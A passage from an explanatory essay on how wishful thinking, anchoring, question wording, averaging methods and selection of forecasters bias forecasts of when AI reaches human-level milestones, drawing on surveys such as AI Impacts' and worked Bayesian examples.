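Hardly anyone has tested whether wishes affect beliefs about AI. *Unaware or Unaccepting* (Meikle, 2018), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Utah, reports six studies. All the participants lived in the United States. Meikle recruited them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and paid them 10 to 30 cents each. In the last three studies, participants rated their agreement on a scale from 1 to 7.

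| Study | People | What they answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 213 | When computers will manage, or already managed, each of twelve tasks | For four tasks already achieved, median answers of 2020 to 2030 |
| 2 | 388 | When there will be a 50% chance of human-level AI, or of a computer passing for human in an hour's written chat | 2040 and 2030; earlier surveys of AI experts had given 2045 and 2040 |
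| 3 | 455 | What $1 grows to in 20 and 40 years at a given rate, without calculating | At 100% a year, over 90% guessed too low |
| 4 | 802 | Whether they agree with what their own assumptions about computer intelligence imply | 4.29 when computers are compared with humans, 4.54 with chimpanzees |
| 5 | 639 | Whether they agree with four predictions about AI | 4.16 with no consequence attached, 4.15 with a pleasant one, 3.66 with an unpleasant one |
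| 6 | 909 | Whether machines will help people with essentially all jobs, or replace them | 4.09 for helping, 3.48 for replacing |

The first three studies are mainly about underestimating progress, and they disagree about whether the public does so. In September 2017, the median participant expected a computer to beat a professional poker player in 2020, although one had already done so that January, and 7% said it would never happen. But in the second study, the public's dates for human-level AI were earlier than the experts', the opposite of what Meikle had predicted. He could not test whether the difference was statistically significant because he lacked the experts' individual answers. The experts' answers were also between four and eight years old.

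A later date from the public is not necessarily a mistake either. Meikle asked Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, when self-driving cars would cover 90% of the miles driven in the United States. Russell described himself as more pessimistic than most experts and answered 2025 or 2030. The median answer from a hundred people on Mechanical Turk was 2055. By the end of 2025, humans still drove nearly all of those miles.

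The fourth study comes closest to showing that people reject their own conclusions. Participants chose how much more intelligent humans are than computers, or the reverse, and how fast computers improve. Meikle then showed them what their answers implied after fifty years. Someone who said that humans are a thousand times more intelligent, and that computers improve by 50% a year, was told that computers would end up about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans. Other participants answered the same questions about chimpanzees instead of humans. People agreed less with the implications of their own answers when computers overtook humans than when they overtook chimpanzees.

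Across the whole sample, the difference was only a quarter of a point. Many participants chose growth so slow that it led to no unwelcome conclusion. At 1% a year, humans who start out a thousand times more intelligent are still about 600 times more intelligent after fifty years. Among the 318 people who chose growth of 50% or more, the difference was larger (4.31 against 4.89).

Even 4.31 is on the agreeing side of the scale, so it is a little too strong to say that these people accepted the growth rate and rejected its implications. They could also have a respectable reason to doubt the figure of 600,000. Someone who picks 50% has probably not thought about fifty years of compounding, and on seeing the result may sensibly decide that the growth could not last so long. That reason applies equally to the chimpanzee version, so only the gap between the two versions suggests wishful thinking.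 The gap could also arise because overtaking chimpanzees is a less remarkable achievement.

Studies 5 and 6 show larger differences but are harder to interpret. One prediction in Study 5 was that computers would be capable of most human tasks by 2060. The unpleasant version added that this would create mass unemployment, and the pleasant version that it would free people to pursue their passions. Someone who expects the technology by 2060 could still disagree with the unpleasant version because they doubt it would cause mass unemployment. Some of the pleasant additions were also much easier to accept than the unpleasant ones. If every car drives itself, passengers can obviously sleep (the pleasant addition), but banning human drivers (the unpleasant one) takes a further political decision. Study 6 has the same problem because its unpleasant version included widespread poverty.

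Taken at face value, the effect in Study 5 is modest, at about 0.4 standard deviations. A random person from the neutral group would agree more strongly than a random person from the unpleasant group about 61% of the time. Agreement on a seven-point scale cannot be converted into years. Meikle also expected people to resist unpleasant outcomes especially strongly when growth was fast, but Study 6 showed no clear sign of that.

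The work later became a journal article, Meikle and Bonner's *Unaware and Unaccepting*. The University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to 'exponential growth bias,' study finds* (2024) describes it as two experiments with several hundred people. According to that account, participants rejected unwelcome implications even when they had predicted the growth rate themselves. None of them was a forecaster, and the dissertation's data predate ChatGPT by about five years. The experiments are some evidence that dread makes members of the public doubt rapid progress. If the programmer with the newsletter reacts the same way, their stated 50% is too low.

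### Accusations in both directions

People who follow AI closely usually allege the reverse when they argue with each other. In *The AI Timelines Scam* (2019), Jessica Taylor argued that incentives in the field distort public opinion toward early dates, because a researcher or company that promises results soon attracts more money and attention than one that promises them in fifty years. To show the extent of the distortion, she cited a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected the "singularity", a runaway acceleration of technology, within ten years.

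In the comments, Scott Alexander agreed that businesses' dates were probably too early, but objected that most of the people he knew who argued for early dates worked at nonprofits and had not taken their dates from industry. He also thought she could have written an equally convincing essay about bias toward late dates. Another commenter replied that nonprofits and universities have incentives too, because a technology with great dangers brings business to people who sell advice about it.

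Others thought that the pressure in 2019 was towards later dates instead. Researchers remembered the "AI winters", periods when disappointed funders had abandoned the field, and feared that another burst of hype would end the same way. A late date sounded more scientific. Anyone who shares that fear today still has a reason to shade their forecast later. One objection to early dates in *On January 1 2030 there will be no AGI*, a sceptic's forum post, is that talk of AGI sounds "way too millennialist", meaning too much like prophecies of the end of the world. Someone who dreads sounding like a prophet may prefer 2045 to 2029 regardless of the evidence.

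*Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* claims that Open Philanthropy, where Davidson and Cotra worked, expected AGI too late, on poor grounds, and promoted its views at the expense of better ones. The post invites readers to prove this wrong. According to the post, the organisation's thinking as late as 2020 centred on Cotra's median of thirty years to AGI, and its leaders tended to expect it even later than she did. If the post is right, the late-leaning starting estimate comes from an organisation with a late-leaning culture, though readers can check Davidson's formula without knowing anything about his employer.

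Fear is the motive whose direction of bias is hardest to determine. *Consider chilling out in 2028* (2025) suggests that some people who expect disaster from AI are expressing distress that began in infancy. On this account, people hurt before they had words or clear memories may come to experience the whole world as threatening. They then find real problems and describe them ever more desperately because they need someone to respond to their pain. When they gather, they confirm each other's sense of doom. The author admits that this may not be happening, that it would be hard to disprove, and that the dangers of AI may be real anyway.

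But fear can also make a late date attractive. In the discussion of that post, an *AI 2027* co-author said that his median had moved about a year later over the previous year, and that this had been "really nice, psychologically". A wish for comfort could explain that shift, just as distress could explain why his dates had been early. Ordinary plans may also make a late date attractive. A student halfway through a computing degree, or someone who has saved for thirty years toward a pension, has reason to hope that the world will stay roughly as it is.

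### Whether a motive is evidence

All these stories are easy to reverse. The same fact about a person can explain an error in either direction:

| Fact about the forecaster | Why the date would be too early | Why the date would be too late |
|---|---|---|
| Works on AI safety | The work matters more if danger is near | The work can succeed only if there is time |
| Works for an AI company | Investors like quick results | Regulators leave a distant technology alone |
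| Is frightened of AI | Dread makes the danger feel close | A late date is a relief |
| Programs for a living | Daily use of AI makes its progress vivid | Nobody wants to be replaced |

Alexander's objection can be put in terms of Bayes factors. How strongly a motive suggests that an early date is too early depends on how much more often critics can find one when the date is too early than when it isn't. Suppose critics can find a motive for 90% of the forecasters whose dates are too early and for 80% of the others. Finding one then multiplies the odds that a date is too early by 90/80, or 1.125, which raises a 50% probability to 53%. If critics can find a motive for everyone, the factor is 1 and finding one doesn't change the odds.

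The psychological literature on AI has the same weakness. Davies and Roy-Stang (2025), in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, review many biases that might affect judgments about AI. A film may make AI seem more dangerous if it is about killer robots, or safer if it is cheerful. Neglecting how often similar projects succeeded could lead people to underestimate or overestimate the difficulty of a milestone. Davies and Roy-Stang propose studies to test whether the biases operate as predicted, whereas most accusations of motivated reasoning are made without such a test.

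Taylor replied to Alexander that a court doesn't refuse to hear a case because a lawyer could have argued the other side, since some cases turn out stronger than others. She did not believe she could have made an equally good case for bias toward late dates without lying. This is a fair reply to the claim that motives can never count as evidence. A company head who will earn a fortune if investors believe a 2028 forecast has a stronger and more specific incentive than someone who would merely enjoy being right. But a strong case needs a comparison, such as how the same person's forecasts changed when the incentive did, and a list of pressures on one side does not provide one.

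People with a real motive for making a claim can still be right. Six years after the exchange, one participant who had criticized the hype said they had been far too doubtful about AI's practical impact. They added that the people promoting AI in 2019 had been right that others underrated it, "whatever their incentives".

The disagreement may also have little to do with motives. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disputes over whether AGI will transform society are best understood as philosophical disagreements about how technology has changed in the past and will change in the future. The two starting estimates fit this account, since one is based on seventy years of failure and the other on a recent trend. People who disagree about which history matters can reach very different dates without wishful thinking.

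A forecast can still be biased even if the forecaster's motives could push it either way. The programmer with the newsletter may feel both pressures, and one may be stronger than the other. The objection shows only that nobody can work out the net direction of the bias by listing the pressures.

### Checks that can tell the difference

A useful check must give different results for biased and unbiased forecasters. Waiting for the date to pass is a poor check in the short run. *Consider chilling out in 2028* proposes that people who fear AI should reconsider if the world still feels much the same in 2028, and asks how they could tell by then whether distress had distorted their predictions. The first reply objects that most people with fairly early dates expect AGI between about 2032 and 2037, so an uneventful 2028 would hardly surprise them. The invented forecaster gives a 34% chance by the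 end of 2028. If distress has doubled that figure, it should be 17%. The chance that the milestone has not arrived by then is 66% on the stated forecast and 83% on the lower one, so its absence would favour the distress explanation by a factor of only about 1.26.

The quickest check is for the forecaster to imagine, before doing any calculation, that the answer is 2028 and then that it is 2040, and to write down which would be worse news. For the programmer, 2028 means losing a job and 2040 means having misled the newsletter's subscribers. If 2040 feels worse, that suggests a bias would probably run toward earlier dates, but it does not show that there is one. Bar-Hillel and Budescu's participants presumably wanted the money, but wanting it did not change their estimates.

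Imagining that a piece of evidence had the opposite result is more informative. Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper (1979) gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies of whether it deters murder, one finding that it does and one that it does not. Both groups thought the study supporting their own view was better conducted, even though the researchers had swapped the methods between the two findings for half the readers. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston found that asking people to be fair and unbiased did not help, but asking whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had found the opposite reduced the bias considerably.

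The forecaster can apply the same test to the evidence on programming. The forecaster might object that Naam's figures from inside OpenAI cover a few months at a single company. Would they have raised that objection if the figures had shown AI completing longer and longer tasks? METR's estimate of the doubling time fell when it expanded its set of tasks. If the estimate had risen, the forecaster might have asked many more questions about how METR chose the new tasks.

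A stricter version is to judge the evidence before knowing which way it points. Suppose the forecaster read Naam's figures and judged them 1.5 times as likely if the milestone comes after 2030. The stated 50% already includes this adjustment. A friend then describes how another company collected similar figures, without revealing the result, and asks how much a slowdown would count. The forecaster says a factor of 2. The forecaster gave less weight to the result they had already seen, as one would expect from someone who would rather not hear about a slowdown. Using 2 instead of 1.5 for Naam's figures would change the odds of reaching the milestone by 2030 from even to 3 to 4, or 43%.

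One such gap could easily be noise, since people seldom give the same number twice. A pattern across several pieces of evidence is more informative. If only noise separated the blind judgments from the others, five gaps would all point in the same direction about one time in sixteen. Even a consistent gap may not justify changing the forecast, because the blind judgments may contain errors of their own.

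Forecasters can check themselves for bias by writing down in advance how each possible result would change their forecast. For example, the result might be whether a report appears by a certain date of an AI maintaining a large product for three months without a programmer. Suppose a forecaster gives this report a 60% chance of appearing if the milestone arrives by the end of 2030, and a 20% chance otherwise. The report would then have a Bayes factor of 3, so it would triple the odds that the milestone arrives by then. The chances of no report are 40% and 80%, so its absence would halve the odds. Starting from 50%, the forecast should rise to 75% if the report appears and fall to 33% if it doesn't. A forecaster who plans to raise the forecast in the first case but leave it unchanged in the second is being inconsistent.

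Motivated reasoning works largely by stopping the search for flaws early on one side, so it helps to set the search time for each side in advance. A forecaster might, for example, spend two hours looking for flaws in the time-horizon trend and two hours looking for flaws in the case for a slowdown. Equal time does not guarantee equal effort, but a forecaster who logs the objections can easily notice an imbalance, such as nine to one side and none to the other.

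Incentives may affect what people say more than what they believe. Alexander suggested surveying AI researchers about what they would feel uncomfortable saying, and forecasters can ask themselves the same question. The programmer writes down the median they would give to an employer, to the newsletter's subscribers and in an anonymous bet. If the answers are 2035, 2029 and 2032, the audience is affecting the number, and the bet is probably the best guide to what the programmer believes. This check cannot detect a wish that has already shaped the belief. Rewarding football fans for accuracy did not eliminate their wishful thinking.

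If dread is pulling a forecaster's dates earlier, as the distress hypothesis holds, it should do so most for frightening milestones and least for harmless ones that need similar abilities. To check this, the forecaster could date an AI that carries out a long cyberattack unaided and an AI that restores a large museum's digital archive unaided, after a software engineer has confirmed that the two jobs are about equally difficult. If the forecaster dates the cyberattack five years earlier, they need a reason for the difference other than fear, such as more money going into cyberattacks. A person whose dread leads them to look away should date the cyberattack later instead, so the check can distinguish between these two effects of fear.

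## Checking for anchors and the wording of the question

A forecaster with no stake in the answer can still drift toward a number they have just read, or answer differently depending on how the question is worded. Researchers can test for these effects more easily than for wishful thinking, because they can give people different numbers or wordings and compare the answers.

### Numbers that stick

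Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune marked from 0 to 100, asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number where it stopped, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45 among those who saw it stop at 65. An irrelevant difference of 55 points in the starting number therefore shifted the median estimate by 20 points, about 36% as much. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

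An anchor can also come from a person's own unfinished calculation. Tversky and Kahneman gave one group of high-school students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and gave another group the same numbers in rising order. The first group's median estimate was 2,250 and the second's was 512, while the right answer is 40,320. The students had apparently multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upward by far too little.

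The number on the wheel had no connection to the United Nations, but a published AI forecast may contain information about AI. Moving toward it is sensible if the size of the move matches how informative the forecast is. One way to tell a sensible move from anchoring is to see what happens when the published number turns out to be wrong. Suppose someone's own median is the end of 2032. They read that a respected group's median is the end of 2028, give it equal weight, and move to the end of 2030. They then learn that 2028 was the group's most likely single year, and that its median was the end of 2030. Equal weight now gives the end of 2031. If they stay at the end of 2030 because it has come to feel right, the one-year difference is anchoring.

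The Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger effect on the public's estimates of extinction risk, in work that accompanied its 2022 forecasting tournament. People asked simply for a percentage typically put the risk from AI at a few percent. When the institute showed people examples of very unlikely events with their odds, the median answer was below one in a million. Anchoring may not fully explain the difference, because someone who writes "1%" to mean "hardly any chance" might have needed the examples to see how to express a smaller one. The test also covered risk rather than dates, and a forecaster choosing between 30% and 60% can change the answer by a factor of two at most.

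### Whether published dates act as anchors

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang came closer to testing AI dates directly in a March 2024 experiment with 2,440 American adults, described in UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Three groups each read that experts expected AI able to replace workers in many professions to arrive in a different year (2026, 2030 or 2060), and a fourth saw no date. Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's.

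The dates made little difference to those estimates. If they had shifted answers as much as the wheel of fortune did, the 34 years between 2026 and 2060 would have put the groups' answers about 12 years apart. The effects on worry were also small, and only the 2060 version significantly raised worry about job loss. The researchers suggest that people may have found 2060 more believable than the nearer dates.

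So a critic cannot assume that someone who has read *AI 2027* is anchored on 2027. But the experiment does not rule out anchoring among people who follow AI closely. Its participants read one date once, while the author of an AI newsletter sees the same few dates every week. They were also asked about their jobs, not about when AI would arrive, and someone may doubt that AI will take their job soon without doubting the arrival date they read.

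### Asking by year or by probability

The wording of the question has a larger and better-documented effect. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports AI Impacts' October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. AI Impacts asked 1,714 of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some gave the probability that this would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years, while others gave the number of years until it was 10%, 50% and 90% likely. AI Impacts assigned the two versions at random, so the groups should have had similar beliefs.

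Counting from 2023, the 50% date was 34 years away (2057) for researchers who gave probabilities for fixed years, and 17 years away (2040) for those who gave years for fixed probabilities. AI Impacts had found a gap in the same direction in 2016 and 2022.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, gives the median answers before any curve-fitting:

| Researchers gave | Median answers |
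|---|---|
| The number of years until it is 10%, 50% and 90% likely | 5, 20 and 50 years |
| The probability within 10, 20 and 40 years | 10%, 30% and 50% |

For a date twenty years ahead, the typical researcher in one group gave the milestone a 50% chance and the typical researcher in the other gave it 30%, a 2.3-fold difference in odds. A similar gap appears for a single job. When asked about 2043, the median researcher gave a 50% chance that AI could fully automate the work of a retail salesperson. But only about 15% of researchers chose 2043 or later when they were asked for the year at which that chance would reach 50%.

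The effect also appears outside AI Impacts' surveys. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) analysed forecasts from 296 AI researchers, most of whom answered in autumn 2019. The forecast wait for human-level AI was 57% shorter when researchers named years for fixed probabilities, so a ten-year wait in the other format would be about four years in this one.

But the gap does not always appear. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when an AI would have feelings or perceptions of its own, and found no significant difference between the two formats. They also point out a flaw in asking for the year at a given probability, since people could not answer "never". Someone who sees a 30% chance that a milestone never arrives cannot accurately say when it becomes 90% likely, and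 any year they give will make their forecast look earlier than it is.

Nobody knows which format is more accurate. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this in the preprint of the 2023 survey and give the two equal weight. A forecaster who has only answered in one format should at least try the other.

### All tasks or all occupations

The gap is even larger between two questions that look nearly identical. In 2023, AI Impacts asked another 774 researchers when machines would be able to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or come close. Yet the combined forecast for occupations was 69 years later than the one for tasks.

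AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the survey that produced the 2042 date already quoted, repeated both questions in December 2024. Portfolio reports that the date for all occupations had also moved earlier, to 2098.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% date, all tasks | 50% date, all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
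| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The respondent counts include everyone in each survey's analysis, but fewer people answered each question. The gap is smaller than in 2022, but it is still more than twice the forecast time until the "all tasks" milestone.

Grace and colleagues do not know the cause but suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks told researchers to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some people may picture physical work when they think of occupations but not when they think of tasks. Others may estimate when employers will adopt the machines, although both questions told them to consider only what is feasible.

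The questions leading up to the one about occupations may also affect the answers. Researchers first had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. They then had to name an occupation they expected to be among the last automated, and estimate a date for that too. Anyone who has just pictured the hardest case has a late date in mind when they reach the main question. Researchers most often named "computer and mathematical" jobs, a category that includes programmers. In the same survey, they gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to build an online payment site from scratch by 2028.

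Researchers also estimated how far their own area of AI had come toward human-level performance since they started working in it. Extending that rate of progress gives a median of 19 more years, which is closer to the direct forecast of 24 years for all tasks than to the direct forecast of 93 years for all occupations.

### Why wording can outweigh bias

Suppose a critic thinks AI researchers are too optimistic and moves their forecast from 2047 to 2052. The new date is still 64 years earlier than 2116, the answer to the other question. The choice of question changes the date far more than the correction does, and the critic may not have realized they were making one.

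The wording of the question can also change an individual forecast much more than a correction for wishes does. The invented forecaster's median wait is 4 years. Doubling it to 8, as the change of format did to the researchers' wait, lowers the chance of the milestone by the end of 2030 from 50% to 34%. The blind judgment of Naam's figures, in the checks for wishes, lowered the same chance only to 43%. Multiplying the wait by 3.9, as the change from tasks to occupations did, would lower the chance to 21%, a larger correction than anything in the research on wishful thinking supports.

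To correct a belief for bias, you have to know what the belief is. Adamczewski notes that a purist might call the experts' opinion undefined or unstable rather than say that the experts disagree. If someone gives 34% in one format and 50% in another, it makes little sense to ask whether wishful thinking has added five points until they decide which number they mean.

### From many answers to one headline date

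The published date also depends on how an analyst combines the researchers' answers. Each researcher gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The analyst fits a curve to each researcher's pairs and then merges the curves. Adamczewski repeated both steps with the 2023 data to see how much each one affects the date.

The group's forecast barely moved when Adamczewski replaced AI Impacts' fitted curves with curves that match every answer exactly. The curve-fitting had looked like the weaker step because AI Impacts used the gamma distribution, a type of curve with only two adjustable numbers, which often cannot pass through all three of a person's points. One respondent thought the milestone 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which makes the odds hundreds of times too high.

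The choice between the mean and the median for combining forecasts made a large difference. Suppose three people give a milestone a 2%, 5% and 65% chance of happening by 2040. The median is 5%, but the one confident person raises the mean to 24%. For 2090, the same people say 30%, 95% and 99%. The median is then 95%, but the one doubter lowers the mean to 75%. In this example, the median gives a lower probability than the mean for the early date and a higher one for the late date. Adamczewski found this pattern for every milestone he examined.

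He also pooled the answers about tasks and occupations, since he regards them as two wordings of one question. His version of the survey's headline result looks very different from the earlier ones:

| Analysis of the 2023 survey | 20% likely by | 50% likely by | 80% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

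Adamczewski's figure of 2110 for occupations differs slightly from the published 2116. The 50% date moves from 2047 to 2073 even though the researchers' answers stay the same. He does not claim that 2073 is more accurate. He has moderate confidence that pooling is an improvement, and very low confidence that using the median is. The averaging method does not always matter this much. The 50% date hardly changed when Zhang and colleagues compared a mean with a method based on medians in their 2019 data.

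When other publications report these dates, they usually give only the earlier one. Adamczewski looked at 20 papers that cited the 2023 survey and found that seven gave at least one of the two dates. Six of those gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both. A forecaster who remembers that "AI researchers expect it by 2047" is remembering one analysis of one question, and should look up the results of the others before using 2047 to check their own forecast.

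### Asking a language model

A forecaster may ask a language model for a second opinion, but models have systematic errors of their own. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, asked six models to estimate the dates of scientific advances that became public between January 2024 and March 2026. For advances that came after their training data ended, all six tended to give dates that were too late. The median error ranged from four months for Llama 3.3 to 26 months for GPT-4o.

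Part of this lateness could come from the design of the test, which contains only advances that had happened by March 2026. If a model correctly judges that a discovery could come at any time in the next ten years, it will look late on every discovery that came early, and the test leaves out those that have not happened yet. One question avoids this problem because it was about the future. In April 2026 the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of how well AI operates a computer, was 79.6%, and the models had to predict when it would reach 83%. It did so in May, earlier than every model had predicted, but this is only one case.

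The models' answers also bunched on a few dates, which Wu and colleagues call an "anchor-point effect". A model's answer of, say, June 2028 may therefore reflect its tendency to give certain dates more than anything about the milestone. This effect differs from Tversky and Kahneman's anchoring because nobody had shown the models a number.

Asking several models does not solve this, because their answers may share a source. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similar catastrophe. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% among 1,321 AI researchers who answered the same question in 2023. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations, and Kauk thinks their answers probably repeat what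 people have written. The question was about risk, but people have also published many AI timeline forecasts, so if five models all answer 2031, they may be relying on the same few surveys.

### Three answers on three days

A forecaster can run a small version of these experiments alone, by answering the same question in different forms before looking at anyone else's forecast. The procedure takes about two weeks:

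1. Write out the milestone's definition in full and put it at the top of each day's page. Stay away from other people's dates, including a language model's, until the last step.
2. On the first day, give the probability that the milestone arrives by each of several years. Include some distant ones, such as 2040 and 2060, because a list that stops at 2035 suggests that the answer lies before then.
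3. About a week later, and without looking at the first page, give the dates by which the milestone is 20%, 50% and 80% likely. "Never" is an allowed answer.
4. After another week, give a waiting time in years such that a longer wait and a shorter one are equally likely.
5. Compare the three pages and look for the reasons behind any differences. Write down a single forecast, and only then read other people's.

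The surveys support comparing the year and probability formats. They did not test whether people answer differently when asked for a calendar date or a waiting time, so asking for the waiting time is a precaution. People tend to round calendar dates to years such as 2030 and waiting times to five or ten years, so someone who relies on round numbers is likely to give inconsistent answers. Forecasters will still remember their earlier answers after a week, and those who have already published a number will tend to return to it. The differences between their answers are therefore probably smaller than if different people had answered each version.

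The invented forecaster gives three conflicting answers. The table converts each into the other forms, using the width of the original curve:

| Form of the question | Answer | Median wait | Chance by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability by the end of 2030 | 45% | about 5 years | 45% |
| Date at which it is 50% likely | End of 2028 | 2 years | 66% |
| Waiting time | 8 years | 8 years | 34% |

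The last column averages 48%, close to the forecaster's stated 50%, but the forecaster should not stop there, because two of the answers are about other milestones. When giving the date, the forecaster had pictured an AI that writes all of a company's code while a few programmers still decide what to build. The definition requires the AI to replace all of the programmers, so the forecaster moves the date a year later, to the end of 2029, which corresponds to a 57% chance by the end of 2030.

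When estimating the waiting time, the forecaster had pictured companies that had already let their programmers go, and so had included about three years for contracts, caution and office politics. The definition requires only an AI that can replace the programmers. Without those years, the wait is 5 years, which corresponds to 45%. The forecaster rereads the first day's answer and finds nothing to change.

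The three answers are now 45%, 57% and 45%. The forecaster can find no further reason for the difference and does not know which format is best, so they weight all three equally, as AI Impacts' surveys did with their two formats. The average is 49%, too close to the stated 50% to justify changing it. The two misreadings had nearly cancelled out. If the forecaster had misread only the question about the date, the plain average would have been too high.

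The medians still range from 3 to 5 years, or from the end of 2029 to the end of 2031. Rewording the question moves the forecast by more than three months, and the forecaster can say so if someone argues that the newsletter has made it three months too early.

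## Weighing other people's forecasts by selection and by record

The forecaster has now written down a single forecast and can read other people's. Published forecasts may contain information the forecaster lacks, but the people who publish them are not a random sample of well-informed people. Someone who expects AGI soon has more reason to study AI and to publish a date, so published dates may be too early. The record of these forecasts suggests the opposite correction, toward earlier dates, because over the last two years most forecasters expected AI to progress more slowly than it did.

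### Who enters the field

AI Impacts argues that people's views on timelines depend partly on what they know about AI and partly on other things, such as general optimism about technology. People who start out expecting fast progress are more likely to become AI researchers, and researchers who think human-level AI is feasible soon are more likely to work on it.

Selection of this kind can shift a survey even if nobody reasons badly. In a group of 200 equally well-informed students, half might expect AGI in 2040 and half in 2070. If 30 of the 2040 group and 10 of the 2070 group become AI researchers, the researchers' average date is about 2047, while the average for all 200 students is 2055.

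AI Impacts looked for this effect in a collection of public predictions compiled by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit. The median researcher working on AGI expected it about two decades sooner than the median AI researcher outside that subfield. AI researchers gave earlier dates than people outside the field, though that comparison rests on an ambiguous sample. All the samples are small, and the statements since 2000 include 13 by AGI researchers, 16 by other AI researchers, 6 by futurists and 6 by anyone else.

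Expertise could produce the same gap. People who work on AGI may know about promising results that others haven't heard of, which would make their earlier dates the better ones. AI Impacts acknowledges that this is hard to rule out. Asking people for a forecast when they begin their training and again some years later would help distinguish selection from expertise. Early dates from the start would suggest selection, while dates that moved earlier as people learned more would suggest expertise or the influence of colleagues. MIRI's collection records what people said in public, so it can't show what they believed before they joined the field.

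AI Impacts treats the gap between groups' forecasts as a rough upper limit on the bias, and attributes most of that bias to the smaller group. If one person in ten works on AGI and expects it 20 years sooner than the other nine do, the AGI researcher's forecast is 18 years earlier than the average of all ten, while the others' forecasts are 2 years later than it.

The argument applies only to dates that rest on personal judgment. An enthusiast and a sceptic who both extend METR's time horizon from 3 hours to a work-year will count the same 9.4 doublings, though they may still disagree about whether a work-year is the right threshold.

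### Who publishes a date

Even within one field, some people are more likely than others to publicly state a date. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* points out that people tend to state views they think others don't share, which favours both very early and very late dates. But someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has more reason to write about it than someone who expects it in a hundred, and publishers prefer alarming books.

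The people who collect predictions can add to the problem. The inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, which requires it to pass for human in a written conversation. MIRI's collection included Kurzweil's side of the bet as a prediction but left out Kapor's.

A similar error can happen even when no one is careless. AI Impacts imagines ten people who each expect AI in a different decade of this century and each write a book about the year 2050. Only the five who expect AI before 2050 have a reason to mention it. Someone who collects predictions from all ten books will find five, with a median in the 2020s, although the median for all ten authors is about 2050.

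Surveys should suffer less from this, because answering takes little effort and is usually anonymous, and people answer because someone asked them. AI Impacts therefore compared surveys with voluntary statements and found that the median forecast was earlier in the statements, by less than a decade at a very rough estimate.

These gaps of one or two decades come from a time when forecasters typically expected to wait decades. Adding twenty years to the invented forecaster's four-year wait would move the median to the end of 2050. It would also mean assuming that expertise explains none of the difference between the groups.

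### Dates just within a lifetime

According to a popular claim, people predict that marvellous technologies will arrive in the last years of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, named this the Maes-Garreau law. Pattie Maes, a researcher at MIT, had collected predictions of when people would be able to copy their minds into a computer. She found that each person's date matched the year they would turn seventy, but nobody kept her data.

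Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested whether people tend to predict that human-level AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the expected death. If the dates were spread evenly over the sixty years around the expected deaths, about 17% would fall in that range.

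If everyone expected AI at the end of their own life, older people would predict much shorter waits than younger people. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017 between age and predicted wait, which is almost zero. This is evidence against one strong form of wishful thinking. This pattern could still hold for predictions about mind-copying, which would save a person from death more directly than human-level AI would.

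Armstrong and Sotala found some support for another old joke, that AI is always twenty years away. Of the 95 predictions in their data, 34 placed human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. That range suits predictors because it is soon enough to make their work seem relevant but too far off for anyone to prove them wrong during their careers.

Armstrong and Sotala's conclusion that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's was based on a faulty comparison. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had misread a spreadsheet column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, taking it to record whether the person was an expert. Kurzweil and several others were therefore in both groups.

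Armstrong then regrouped the data by occupation. The share of predictions falling 10 to 25 years ahead was 54% for AGI researchers, 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. The groups differ, as AI Impacts' argument requires, but the samples are so small that a few more or fewer predictions in that range would change these percentages a lot.

### Counting one opinion twice

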